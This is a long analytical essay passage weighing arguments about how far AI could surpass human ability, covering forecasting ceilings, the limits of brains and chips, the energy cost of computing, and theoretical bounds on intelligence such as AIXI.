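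In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, a list of possible gaps in the argument that AI threatens human existence, Grace (2022) objects that individual intelligence explains little of human success. She compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an ordinary person in modern America. Alice may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across an ocean. Bob's advantage comes from discoveries that millions of people made, shared and saved, and from institutions that let strangers work together. Grace writes that without that inheritance, a single human intelligence achieves almost nothing, just "a piece of rope after millions of lifetimes".

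This objection doesn't save the argument that these limits would hold back a capable AI. Chaos and computational complexity limit a civilisation as much as a single brain. All eight billion people together couldn't predict Heninger's pinball beyond about a dozen bounces, yet people have still reached the Moon. The objection does undermine the idea that, because 20 watts was enough for a human, a small AI could do great things on its own. Human achievements show what is possible for a system with billions of members and thousands of years in which to learn.

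The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with John von Neumann among them. Grace argues that we should therefore not expect an AI somewhat more intelligent than one person to build better weapons than a hundred thousand people can. On this view, an AI twice as intelligent as anyone else could sell its work and buy a larger share of the technology that everyone else already had, but it would not get technology twice as good.

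However, unlike Alice, an AI can start by reading much of what humanity has written. Grace's best guess is that AI systems will be better than people both at extracting what is useful from it and at coordinating with one another. She thinks this may put them in an even stronger position than a comparison of individual intelligence suggests. AI systems could also use far more energy than one person does. A one-gigawatt power station could run the equivalent of 50 million brains if computers were as efficient as brains.

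The thinking behind the whole inheritance also took less energy than it might seem. Suppose that 117 billion people have ever lived, for an average of 20 years each. All their brains together would have used about 47 terawatt-years of energy, less than the world now consumes in two and a half years. That figure leaves out the farms, mines and laboratories, and the centuries that people spent finding out which ideas worked.

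Grace sees obstacles that an AI couldn't overcome by reading. Some knowledge exists only in habits, in skills that people learn from one another, and in the design of factories, though AI systems might get access to these too. A modern person's power also depends on rights, social position and being paid. If the owners of AI systems keep the proceeds of the systems' work, the systems won't accumulate wealth as a talented employee might. Unlike the speed of light, this is a limit that people impose and could remove. An AI might also find a way around it.

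### The failures that the examples leave out

Moon landings and vaccines are also a selective list, and looking only at successes hides the cases where limits stopped people. People have spent centuries trying to build perpetual-motion machines, end war and stop ageing, and have failed at all three.

This doesn't matter for refuting the claim that limits prevent all great achievements, because one success is enough. But the broader claim that limits seldom stop a determined and intelligent agent is about how often attempts succeed, so testing it requires a list that nobody chose with the results in mind. The chemist Robert Boyle left something close to one in the 1660s, when he wrote down 24 things he hoped science would achieve. People can now fly, remain under water for long periods, find their longitude precisely, and live much longer than Boyle's contemporaries did. They still can't recover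 their youth or build a ship that is certain not to sink. Boyle's list is more useful than a list of triumphs, but it is one man's, and he presumably left out much that he thought hopeless. The successes also took some three centuries and the work of many people.

Past human failures are a sign of room for improvement when the goal was possible and people had not yet found the method. Thermodynamics rules out perpetual motion, so an AI would fail at that too. Making gold was possible, but the alchemists were using chemistry, which can't change one element into another. In 1980 Glenn Seaborg and his colleagues used a particle accelerator to turn bismuth into a minute quantity of gold, at a cost far above the market price. Gamblers had tried for generations to predict roulette before Edward Thorp and Claude Shannon built a pocket-sized computer in 1961 that used the timing of the ball and wheel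 to estimate where the ball would land.

For other failures, nobody knows whether people fell short or the task is impossible. Grace describes what the world might look like if AI had little room to improve on people in the areas that matter. People would soon learn to resist better advertisements, brilliant artificial prosecutors would face equally brilliant defenders, and most conflicts and social problems would remain as hard to solve as they are now. We can't rule this out from the human record, which contains few lasting solutions to such problems. Similarly, seismologists have tried for more than a century to predict the dates of large earthquakes, and they still can't tell whether they have missed the warning signs or there are none.

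## The case that humans with their tools are already close to the ceiling

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* that trained people are already about as good as it is possible to be at some of the skills that matter most in accounts of AI catastrophe. The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published the essay in April 2025. Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity and accept that its capabilities will probably go on increasing indefinitely, but they think people will keep up by using it.

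### Counting the tools as part of the human

Narayanan and Kapoor think the word "intelligence" causes confusion, because nobody has defined it well enough to compare species, let alone measure them all on one scale. They prefer to talk about power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. Like Grace, who compared a Stone Age genius with an ordinary modern American, they attribute the growth of human power to knowledge and tools, because human bodies and brains have hardly changed. Modern people can alter the planet's climate, so in a sense they are superintelligent compared with their ancestors. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay concludes that human ability is "not constrained by biology".

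AI is another of these tools. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore see no useful sense in which an AI is more intelligent than people who act with its help. They count technology as part of H in the formula for headroom, C − H, so H rises whenever the technology improves. Grace makes the same point about art. An AI that made pictures on its own would be much faster than a human artist of 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than one of late 2022, who could use an image generator.

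Narayanan and Kapoor admit that people's slowness sometimes matters a great deal. In chess, a person who teams up with a program can hardly do better than play whatever it recommends. But they think few real tasks require long, rapid calculations or very fast reactions. When a task does, as in running a nuclear reactor, engineers automate the fast part and people keep overall control.

An AI might still have some advantages over a person with an equally capable tool. Grace points out that using a tool takes more effort than using one's own mind. People who can multiply quickly in their heads do it all the time and may buy cheaper groceries as a result, but they don't make better mortgage decisions, because anyone will use a calculator for those. She infers that the gap between an AI and a person with tools could be small for large, important tasks and wider for tasks that need many quick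 decisions. An AI that carries out a whole project can also fit every step to the final goal, whereas a tool that does one step works without information about that goal.

### The two predictions

In many areas, Narayanan and Kapoor say, the ceiling itself is low because much of the error is irreducible, meaning that no forecaster could remove it. Suppose an event has a probability p of happening, given everything anyone could know in advance, and a forecaster gives it a probability q. A common way to score the forecast is to square the difference between q and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A lower score is better, and the average score is

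p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

The first part is the irreducible error and the second is the error a better forecaster could avoid. If p is 70%, the irreducible error is 0.21. A forecaster who says 65% adds only 0.0025, so a perfect forecaster would score hardly any better. Narayanan and Kapoor think skilled people are in roughly this position in several areas, and they name two.

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor predict that "AI will not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They say this applies particularly to teams of people, and especially to people with simple automated tools. They make the same prediction about "persuading people to act against their own self-interest".

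The condition about self-interest excludes much of the existing evidence. In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*, some participants only had to say whether they believed a claim after talking to an AI, so they had nothing to lose. Others could donate a £20 bonus to charity, but people often give to charity without an AI persuading them. Neither result shows whether an AI could talk an engineer into disabling a safety system at the risk of prison.

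Other parts of the predictions are vague. Narayanan and Kapoor don't say how large a lead would be meaningful. They also admit that it isn't clear how much to allow for minor human weaknesses, such as having limited patience or giving probabilities that don't match how often events happen. If an AI persuaded more people than a trained human could, but only because it never tired of arguing, it would be unclear whether the prediction had failed.

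### Why intelligence may matter less for long-term plans

Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over by playing “3-dimensional chess”*, also compare AI with people assisted by AI, but focus on strategy. They expect AI to surpass today's human performance in software, hacking, marketing and at least parts of science. They say this work has short-term goals, because people can judge a program or a bridge design on its own merits when it is finished. A company's ten-year strategy has a long-term goal, and nobody can judge it with confidence until the company has carried it out.

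Barak and Edelman imagine two competing firms, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers, the other run entirely by AI. Since both firms have AI engineers, the second can gain an advantage only from having an AI in charge. They expect that advantage to be small, if there is one at all.

Their reason is that long-term plans run into the same problem as long-range weather forecasts, where a sophisticated model eventually does no better than a rule of thumb. They cite the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who studies superforecasters, people with a measured record of predicting world events far better than most. Tetlock advises forecasters to focus on questions that are too hard for a rule of thumb but don't defeat the best statistical models, because effort makes the most difference there. A chess program can plan to sacrifice its queen because the rules limit its opponent's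 replies, but a business plan with as many moves and countermoves would soon be upset by something nobody had foreseen.

As evidence, Barak and Edelman use a study by Dal Bó and colleagues of Swedish men in well-regarded occupations, which includes their scores on the army's entrance tests:

| Occupation | Cognitive score | Standard deviations above average | Annual earnings (thousand kronor) |
|---|---|---|---|
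| Mayors | 6.2 | 0.6 | 679 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 0.7 | 802 |
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 5.8 | 0.4 | 675 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 6.2 | 0.6 | 1,046 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 0.85 | 1,926 |
| Doctors | 7.4 | 1.2 | 640 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 0.9 | 568 |
| Economists | 7.0 | 1.0 | 530 |
| Political scientists | 6.8 | 0.9 | 513 |

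The chief executives of the largest firms earn three times as much as doctors but have lower scores. They score 0.85 standard deviations above average, higher than only about 80% of people. Barak and Edelman argue that if fast and accurate thinking were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1% of the population, about 3 standard deviations above average. They concede that firms might do better with more intelligent chief executives, but doubt it, because firms that pay so much have a strong reason to choose well.

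The table also contains some evidence for the other side. Chief executives' scores rise steadily with the size of the firm, and those who run the largest firms score almost as high as lawyers. The division into short-term and long-term jobs is also debatable. A reader of the essay objected that science often depends on very long-term plans, such as Richard Hamilton's outline for proving the Poincaré conjecture, which Grigori Perelman eventually turned into a proof. The reader added that many companies think mainly about the next quarter, and many politicians about the next election.

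Heninger's reply for AI Impacts offers another explanation of the Swedish scores. If a good chief executive needs both intelligence and charisma, and few people have an extreme amount of both, firms will choose people who are fairly strong in each, even if more intelligence would always make a leader better. An AI might not face this trade-off.

Heninger also argues that chaos doesn't reduce the skill needed for good long-term decisions, since it is hard to find the right rules of thumb and know when to use them. Chaos does reduce how much each bit of extra intelligence improves those decisions, but not necessarily to zero. He thinks it unlikely that people with specialised AI programs could compete with a superintelligence, because people do badly at many things that don't seem inherently unpredictable. In his view, Barak and Edelman give a reason to expect a smaller gap than one might have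 thought, but not to expect almost no gap.

### Tasks with little value left to gain

On some tasks, such as choosing lunch from a menu, people are close to the ceiling because little value is left to gain. Grace makes the same point about design, using the fork as an example. Most of a fork's value comes from having a handle with prongs at the end, and she supposes that existing forks are already 95% as good as a fork can be. An AI might design new forks a thousand times faster than people, but even a perfect design would be only about 5% more valuable than existing ones. Similarly, people already extract much of the energy in fuel, and no machine could solve Rubik's cubes much more reliably than the best humans.

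Similarly, Heylighen says that programs that calculate the best business or engineering decision from numbers for cost, weight and energy use rarely choose better than an experienced expert. These programs are fairly simple, however, and he allows that AI may eventually make better decisions than people.

Further improvement stays valuable in contests, unlike in forks, because a small lead can win a war or a chess match, though Grace notes that better play on both sides doesn't make the prize any larger. She also expects a lot of headroom in tasks where faster work is more valuable and thinking takes most of the time. Overall, she guesses that there is a lot of headroom, but she doesn't consider it obvious.

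### Where the disagreement is about facts

The main published reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by Scott Alexander and his colleagues. They answer the complaint that nobody can define intelligence with an analogy to size. It may be unclear whether a snake 40 feet long and 6 inches wide is larger than a person, but a jumbo jet certainly is. They think an AI could be just as obviously more intelligent than people.

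They agree that some error is irreducible, but see no reason why the limit should be at the human level. Someone looking for the best possible forecasters would have chosen professional pundits in 1980, individual superforecasters in 2010, and teams of superforecasters in 2020, and would have been wrong every time except perhaps the last. They also argue that evolution never selected people for accurate forecasting. They concede that forecasting is a well-chosen example, and more likely to be near its limit than, say, energy production.

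In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) reply that the point about evolution doesn't address their argument, which is about people with modern training, data and tools. They don't think irreducible error is fixed, since better polling allows better forecasts. Suppose new polls show that, of the events given a 70% chance, half have a 90% chance and half have a 50% chance. The irreducible part of the score then falls from 0.21 to an average of 0.17, for people and AI alike. Narayanan and Kapoor deny only that forecasting benefits from huge amounts of computation the way chess does. They think trained teams with fairly simple tools can already forecast almost as well as their data allow.

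This answers the argument from evolution but doesn't explain the changing record. Much of the progress since 1980 came from finding better forecasters and better ways of combining their answers, so the pundits of 1980 must have been making avoidable errors, whether or not anyone realised it. Today's teams may be doing the same. We can't tell from their scores, because working out how much of a forecaster's error was avoidable requires the true probability p, which nobody observes.

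Another critic, oliviahelens, objects in *AI is Not Normal Technology* that comparing AI with people who use AI makes the conclusion true almost by definition, since the people get credit for every improvement in the AI. People who can use the system they are competing with can match it by copying its answers. The two predictions are more testable than this comparison because the people in them have only simple tools. She also disputes that human weakness is mostly a matter of speed. Even with computers, scientists trying to predict protein shapes had stalled at about 40% accuracy before AlphaFold reached about 90%.

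Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that biologists now use AlphaFold, so human ability has risen to match it. That is fair for a tool that does what its users want, but in most accounts of AI catastrophe the AI has its own goals, and people who depend on it may lose its help just when they need it. Barak and Edelman's partial answer is that checking a solution is often easier than finding one. For example, physicists took centuries to discover quantum mechanics, but undergraduates can learn it. People could therefore safely use many of an untrustworthy AI's ideas, but this works least well for long-term strategies, which Barak and Edelman themselves say nobody can judge in advance.

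Narayanan's position has also changed a little. The 2025 guide said that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, would not produce superintelligence, because many of the obstacles lie outside the systems. In a July 2026 conference talk, AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?*, he said his framework was correct "unless and until" there was a sudden break with the past, and gave recursive self-improvement as a possible cause. He still expected people to benefit, and spoke of a human and AI "co-superintelligence". In *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, he also told Mounk that AI's effects will take decades because so many bottlenecks separate them from its capabilities. That could be true even if people were far below the ceiling, since a hospital can take years to adopt a system that is much better than its doctors.

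Whether AI will go well beyond the best human forecasters is the part of the dispute that evidence can most readily settle. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that it won't. Alexander wrote in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, that he had thought about this prediction longer than any of their others without finding a decisive refutation. By mid-2026 the best AI systems and the best people were too close in forecasting skill to tell which was better, which fits both views. If AI levels off at this level, he reasons, Narayanan and Kapoor may also be right about persuasion and research, at least for the near future. If it keeps improving, people should expect the same in other skills. He thinks the answer should be clear within two years.

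A 2010 study by Daniel Reeves and colleagues found that prediction markets, where people bet on future events, beat simple statistical models by only 3% on sports results and 6% on films' box-office takings. Reeves suggests that the simple models may already be near the limit. In Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, Alexander replies that sports leagues use salary caps and other rules to keep matches unpredictable. In the sports data, the markets' average squared error was 0.04 lower than that of answering 50% every time. Professional forecasters on the website Metaculus, where most questions are about geopolitics, improve on the same baseline by 0.13. World events are therefore more predictable than sport, but this doesn't show how much anyone could improve on the professionals. Alexander thinks there is about a 70% chance that AI will far outperform them.

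## The case that human ability is far from the best possible

Many people who expect superintelligence think evolution stopped far short of the best possible mind when it produced the human brain. In *Science AMA series*, an online question-and-answer session about his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom said humans are probably "the stupidest possible biological species capable of starting a technological civilization". In his view, humans filled this niche because they got there first, not because they were especially well suited to it.

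### The first species to build a civilisation

The reasoning depends on culture changing much faster than intelligence evolves. Suppose a species needs a minimum level of intelligence, T, to build a civilisation. Our ancestors' intelligence rose slowly over millions of years until it passed T. Farming, cities and science then developed within only about 10,000 years, or 400 generations, which gave evolution little time to add more intelligence. The first species to build a civilisation should therefore be only slightly above T.

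This puts humans near a minimum but doesn't show where the maximum is. If the most intelligent possible mind were also only a little above T, humans could be near both. Differences between people are some evidence against such a narrow range. Von Neumann had a human brain, so even neurons can do much better than they do in the average person. But headroom is measured from the best humans, and his example doesn't show that anything could do much better than he did.

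The essay *How minimal is our intelligence?* disputes the earlier step that civilisation followed as soon as people were clever enough. A city needs food that keeps for years, which in practice means grain. Farmers in the Fertile Crescent had an unusual variety of grains and a climate that suited them, but only after the last glacial period ended about 12,000 years ago. The previous warm period, from 130,000 to 110,000 years ago, produced no cities. The essay's explanation is that people then depended on fish for a fatty acid that growing brains need, and could not move away from Africa's lakes and rivers until they evolved a gene for making it from other food, about 80,000 years ago. If this is right, people may have been clever enough to farm tens of thousands of years before conditions allowed it. It would also help explain why farming began in several distant regions within a few thousand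 years.

In that case, humans had time to evolve some way past the minimum. *The Wisdom of Nature* (Bostrom and Sandberg, 2008), a chapter on enhancing the human body, gives figures that suggest how far. A mutation that improves reproductive success by 0.1% takes about 230,000 years to spread from one in 10,000 people to half the population. One that improves it by 10% takes 2,300 years. A delay of 100,000 years was therefore too short for slightly useful mutations to become common but long enough for very useful ones. Humans may be well above T, but a long delay caused by the climate is no reason to think they reached the maximum.

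James Miles, in *We're as Smart as the Universe Gets* (2024), argues that no species anywhere will evolve to be more intelligent than humans. He says that once a species has language and culture, natural selection has nothing left to act on, so intelligence stops rising. This claim is too strong, because culture can also create new selection. For example, the ability to digest milk as an adult spread in the last 5,000 to 10,000 years among people who kept dairy animals. Miles also limits his claim to natural intelligence. Even if he were right about why evolution stops at the human level, engineers need not stop there.

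### Limits that belong to brains

Evidence about the maximum has to come from elsewhere, such as from the limits on human brains. A brain makes up about 2% of a person's weight but uses about 20% of the body's energy, and in newborns it uses about 60%. For most of human history, a child whose brain used more energy was more likely to starve, and one with a larger head was more likely to die at birth. Plentiful food and caesarean sections have already relaxed both limits, as Bostrom and Sandberg point out, and the limit on head size doesn't apply to data centres.

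Scientific American's *The Physical Limits to Genius* describes neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel's theory that cooking made larger human brains possible. The other great apes have 20 to 40 billion neurons and may have to spend eight hours a day finding enough to eat. About 1.5 million years ago, our ancestors began to cook, which let them get far more calories from the same food. Their brains then grew from perhaps 40 billion neurons to 86 billion. If she is right, earlier brains stayed small because our ancestors couldn't get enough calories to support larger ones, even though more neurons would have been useful.

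In *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (2020), the psychologist Thomas Griffiths traces much of human thinking to limits on time, computation and communication. A person has to learn everything from less than a million hours of experience. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go, practised for many human lifetimes before it beat one of the best players in history. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 learned from more than 400 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Griffiths calculates that someone would have to talk nonstop for over 5,000 years to say as much.

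People learn even less from experience when they rarely find out whether they were right. Sotala reproduces the psychologist James Shanteau's 1992 list of occupations in which experts do and don't perform well. It lists weather forecasters, chess masters and livestock judges as performing well, and parole officers, stockbrokers and psychiatrists as performing badly. Weather forecasters face the same task every day and soon see the result. Some of the parole officers' errors may be unavoidable, but an officer also sees only a limited number of cases in a career, while a machine could learn from the records of every case in the country.

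Human communication is slow because nobody can copy the contents of one brain into another. When someone learns Japanese, the next person still has to start from the beginning. Griffiths sees language, teaching and writing as ways of partly overcoming this. Engineers can copy everything one AI has learned to another machine, and Genewein and colleagues add that identical AIs can pool what each one learns as they go, which would help many copies work together.

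Limited computation affects how people solve a Rubik's cube. They break the problem into stages, such as completing one side, and the fastest human methods take about 50 moves. Mathematicians have used computers to prove that 20 moves are always enough. The human methods fit into a short booklet, but the shortest solutions have too little structure for anyone to memorise.

Griffiths regards human thought as a good adaptation to tight limits. He expects machines without those limits to have a different kind of intelligence, but doesn't conclude that they think better than people. People may solve the cube almost as well as is possible with one brain and a few seconds for each decision. A machine with more memory and computing power can do better.

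Some limits may even improve thinking. Neil Lawrence believes that people form deep models of the world because they can take in and express so little information. A machine that exchanges data much faster might never need such models. Genewein and colleagues reply that AI systems seem to acquire human concepts at least partly by learning from human data, but they don't know whether that will be enough.

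### Ten thousand times faster

The largest difference between brains and computers is probably speed. In the online supplement to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, Yudkowsky and Soares estimate how much faster a machine could do human-style thinking. A transistor can switch about a billion times a second, and even the fastest neurons fire only about a hundred times a second. Suppose that doing the work of one neural spike, a single firing of a neuron, takes a thousand switches one after another. Then the machine's advantage is

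10⁹ ÷ (10³ × 10²) = 10⁴,

or 10,000 times. It would do a year's thinking in about 53 minutes, although it would still have to wait for any experiment that ran at ordinary speed.

The estimate assumes that a thousand switches have to happen in sequence. It doesn't cover how large or expensive the machine would be, which would also depend on the hundreds of transistors needed for each neuron, all working at the same time. It also leaves out the work of deciding whether a neuron should fire. Yudkowsky and Soares would be surprised if that took many more than a thousand further steps in sequence, because brains do most of their work in parallel. If it took 100,000, the advantage would fall to about 100 times.

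They offer the figure as a rough lower bound on what physics allows, not as a prediction about any particular machine. It is also consistent with the limit set by the speed of light. In a machine 10,000 times faster than a brain, the hundredth of a second between spikes would shrink to a millionth of a second. Light travels 300 metres in that time, so signals could still cross a machine the size of a large building.

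Current language models show why the order of the steps matters. According to Genewein and colleagues, a model can take in several books within seconds, thousands of times faster than a person can read them. It can do this because it processes many words at once. Writing is slower, since each new word depends on the ones before it. A model that wrote 100 words a second would be only 40 times faster than a person speaking at 150 words a minute.

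Thinking faster also isn't the same as thinking better. A mouse's brain running 10,000 times faster would still not discover relativity. The estimate is therefore most relevant to a machine that already thinks roughly as well as a person and would benefit from more time to think.

### Why evolution has not produced better brains

Nervous systems have been evolving for about 600 million years, so if much better ones were possible, we might expect some animal to have one by now. Scientific American's *The Limits of Intelligence* (2011) reports research suggesting that neurons are close to a physical limit, because each way of improving a brain makes something else worse.

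Signals have further to travel in a larger brain. Thicker axons, the fibres that carry the signals, would speed them up, but doubling the speed requires an axon four times as wide, which uses four times the energy.

Thinner axons would save space and let neurons sit closer together, but they produce more false signals. A neuron sends a signal when protein valves in its membrane, called ion channels, open and let charged atoms through. Heat can also open a channel at random. A thick axon has so many channels that one accidental opening doesn't matter, but in an axon only 150 to 200 nanometres wide it can set off a false signal. According to a study by Simon Laughlin, a neuroscientist at Cambridge, and his colleagues, the brain's thinnest axons probably already produce about six false signals a second, and slightly thinner ones would produce more than 100.

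Laughlin concludes that these axons are close to the physical limit, but he doubts that there is a hard limit on what a whole brain can do and expects diminishing returns instead. Evolution has found ways around such problems before. In rodents, neurons get larger as brains do, so a rodent with as many neurons as a human would need a brain weighing 45 kilograms. Most primate neurons stay small as brains grow, so a human brain weighs only 1.4 kilograms.

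Transistors have a noise problem too. In 2011 the smallest were 22 nanometres across, and Scientific American predicted trouble at about 10 nanometres, where a single stray boron atom could make a transistor behave unpredictably. Engineers have since reduced the problem by changing the transistor's shape so that its most sensitive part needs few or no added atoms. Evolution can't start a design over like this, because every animal along the way has to survive. Heinrich Reichert, a neurobiologist at Basel, compares evolution to building a battleship from modified aeroplane parts.

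Another neurobiologist, Gerhard Roth, points out that honeybees, octopuses, crows and mammals have very different brains but use the same basic circuits for vision, smell and navigation. Perhaps evolution keeps arriving at this arrangement because it is the best one for neurons. Insects, birds and bats have similarly converged on flapping wings, yet a jet aircraft flies much faster than any of them.

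To test whether evolution has left room for a proposed enhancement, Bostrom and Sandberg suggest asking why humans have not already evolved it. If nobody can find a good answer, the enhancement will probably fail or do harm. One good answer is that conditions have changed, as with the food supply. Another is that evolution favours traits that leave the most descendants, and a talent for mathematics may not be one of them. A third is that evolution may have been unable to produce the enhancement. Cells build with proteins in water, so no animal has diamond teeth or a titanium skeleton, and Bostrom and Sandberg think it unlikely that evolution could have made high-performance silicon chips.

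Their chapter is about improving people, but the same answers apply to AI. They add the condition that evolution must also have been unable to get the same effect by other means. Signal speed seems to meet this condition. Quick reactions have been valuable to animals for hundreds of millions of years, yet optical signals still travel about a million times faster than nerve impulses, according to a comparison by Bostrom that AI Impacts repeats. Learning from a few examples is different, because neurons can do it well and natural selection favored animals that did. Humans may be much harder to beat at this kind of learning.

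### Whether chips use too much energy

Evolution also favoured brains that used little energy, and computers may be at a serious disadvantage here. Stiefel and Coggan (2023), in *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence*, argue that chips are so inefficient that no country could power a superintelligence made from them. They estimate the power it would need as

E(ASI) = E(brain) × f × G × s.

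E(brain) is the power of one brain, which they put at 12 watts, and f is how many times more energy a computer needs than a brain to do the same thinking. G is the number of people whose combined intelligence the AI has to surpass, and s is the factor by which it has to surpass them. They set s at 3, because a chimpanzee's brain is about a third the size of a human's.

Stiefel and Coggan derive their value for f from the Blue Brain Project, a Swiss effort to simulate a mouse's brain in great biological detail. Simulating 10 million neurons took 270 kilowatts. A human brain has about 10,000 times as many, so the same kind of simulation would take 2.7 gigawatts. It would also run about 30,000 times slower than a real brain, so they multiply by that number to find the power needed at normal speed. They arrive at an f of 2.7 × 10¹³. An AI that surpassed one person would then need 9.7 × 10¹⁴ watts,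 about 800 times the generating capacity of the United States. One that surpassed all 8 billion people together would need 7.8 × 10²⁴ watts, about 2% of the Sun's total output.

Stiefel and Coggan's results are about four times too high because of an arithmetic error. Dividing 2.7 gigawatts by 12 watts gives about 2.2 × 10⁸, but they use 9 × 10⁸. Even with this corrected, the AI would need 200 times the American supply to surpass one person.

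A more serious problem is that f measures the energy needed to simulate a brain's cells, but a machine might do the brain's work in some other way. By the same reasoning, a computer that played chess as well as one person would need 12 × 2.7 × 10¹³ watts, or about 270 times the American supply. But a phone can beat the world champion, so the reasoning is flawed.

Stiefel and Coggan would reply that chess is a narrow task. They hold that a machine with the full range of human abilities would have to do as much computation as a brain, whatever its design, and that leaving out biological detail would cut the computation by a factor of perhaps a thousand. But nobody knows how much of the activity inside a neuron contributes to thought, and existing AI systems suggest that the reduction can be far larger. Genewein and colleagues list results from 2026 that include a proof about when the equations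 of fluid flow break down and the translation of a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks. AI systems did both, which few people could do, without using more power than a country can generate.

Forethought's figures lead to a very different estimate. It puts a human lifetime of learning at 10²⁴ operations, or about 10¹⁵ a second over 30 years. The best chips of 2025 could do about 10¹³ operations per joule.

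| | Stiefel and Coggan's simulation | Forethought's figures |
|---|---|---|
| Operations per second to match one brain | 4 × 10²³ | 10¹⁵ |
| Operations per joule | 5 × 10⁹ | 10¹³ |
| Power to match one brain | 80 trillion watts | 100 watts |

The two results differ by a factor of nearly a trillion. Newer chips and less precise arithmetic account for a factor of about 2,000, and the rest comes from different estimates of how much computation a brain does. The 100-watt figure is too low for a real machine, because chips seldom reach their best efficiency and need cooling. The estimate of the brain's computation could also be wrong by a factor of a hundred or more. But even if the power needed were 10,000 times higher, it would be one megawatt, a small fraction of what a large data centre uses.

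### What a gigawatt buys

A gigawatt could power 50 million human brains, but how much thinking computers could do with it depends on the efficiency of the chips and on how well the programs use them. If computers needed 100 watts to do the computation of one brain, a gigawatt would be enough for 10 million brains. On Stiefel and Coggan's figures, it would run a single brain, so slowly that one second of thought took about 22 hours.

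Data centres use power on a similar scale to human brains. The International Energy Agency estimates that they consumed about 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, an average of 55 gigawatts, and projects about 1,000 terawatt-hours, or 114 gigawatts, for 2030. All human brains together use 160 gigawatts. However, Forethought estimated in March 2025 that AI accounted for only 10% to 20% of data centres' power use.

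Machines compare worst with people in the energy needed for training. In 2025, before any such model existed, Forethought assumed that training GPT-6 would take 10²⁹ operations, because it expected the growth from GPT-2 to GPT-4 to repeat. At 10¹³ operations per joule, that would take 10¹⁶ joules, or 2.8 terawatt-hours. A one-gigawatt supply could power the training in about 116 days, or a little over three years if the chips ran at a tenth of their best efficiency. A human brain uses about 5,000 kilowatt-hours in 30 years, roughly 500,000 times less. But each person has to learn separately, whereas one training run can serve any number of copies. The training energy is also tiny compared with the consumption of Stiefel and Coggan's smaller superintelligence, which would use 10¹⁶ joules in about ten seconds.

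### How much room remains

Forethought treats the gap between machine training and human learning as room for improvement. If GPT-6's operations were as useful as a brain's, 10²⁹ of them would be five orders of magnitude more than a person needs to learn. Forethought adds another four to ten orders of magnitude because brains are not the best possible learners either. People spend little of their lives in focused study, much of their learning material is poor, and evolution found the brain's methods by blind search. The total is 9 to 15 orders of magnitude, and Forethought uses the midpoint, 12.

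The estimate is rough, as Forethought makes clear, and the first five orders of magnitude may be too many. Griffiths points out that evolution gives people a head start, much as early training on a large body of data does for an AI. The 10²⁴ operations leave out evolution's share of the learning, which an AI starting from nothing would also have to do. Yet everything evolution passes on about how to learn has to fit in a genome of less than a gigabyte. This suggests that a fairly short program could learn as well as a baby does, although finding it might take an enormous search.

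Recent progress gives some idea of how quickly engineers are using up the room for improvement. Genewein and colleagues report that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance has fallen about threefold a year over the past decade. Another ten years at that rate would cut it by a factor of about 59,000, or just under five orders of magnitude. That is well within even the low end of Forethought's range, but past progress can't show that the range is right.

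Chips have less room to improve. Forethought cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that current chip technology could become about 200 times more efficient. Going much further would require new kinds of chips, and the physical limit is about three million times today's efficiency. That limit depends on a guess that each operation erases about ten bits. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing information, might exceed it, though Stiefel and Coggan doubt it could run fast enough.

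AI could also use more power. Forethought estimates that AI's share of the world's electricity could grow a hundredfold from its 2025 level, and that solar power on Earth could increase the energy supply about 3,000-fold. Together with better software and chips, this would allow about 23 orders of magnitude more effective compute, a measure that counts an efficiency gain as if it were extra hardware. These estimates leave out cost, regulation and the time needed to build anything. Each tenfold increase in computing might also bring a smaller improvement than the last, so the estimates don't imply that an AI could be 10²³ times as intelligent as today's.

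There is also a theoretical upper bound on intelligence itself. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who both worked on *From AGI to ASI*, proposed in 2007 to measure an agent's intelligence by its average success at every task that a computer could simulate. The score of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ),

where the sum runs over all such tasks μ. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to earn on a task, and K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the task. Each extra bit halves a task's weight, so simple tasks count most.

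AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter defined, has the highest possible score. It considers every computable explanation of what it has observed, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and chooses the action with the best expected result over all of them. On average, no agent could learn more from the same data. No computer can carry out the full calculation, but programs can approximate it, and they improve with more computing power. The simplest of these programs need rapidly growing amounts of computing power for each equal improvement.

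This theory doesn't treat the human level as special, but the distance from humans to AIXI is a poor guide to what anyone could build, because most of the tasks in the average don't matter to people and a specialised program can beat AIXI on a particular test. Genewein and colleagues nevertheless think AI is unlikely to level off at or near human intelligence, at least if we count groups of AIs working together. They expect diminishing returns or limits on the supply of computing to determine where it stops, and they don't claim to know where that will be.

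## Whether waiting for experiments cancels the gain from faster thinking

An AI that thought 10,000 times faster than a person would still have to wait a week for a week-long cell culture to grow. It could do about 190 years' worth of thinking in the meantime. The wait would cancel most of its advantage if all that thinking were useless without the result, but would matter less the more the AI could work out without the experiment.

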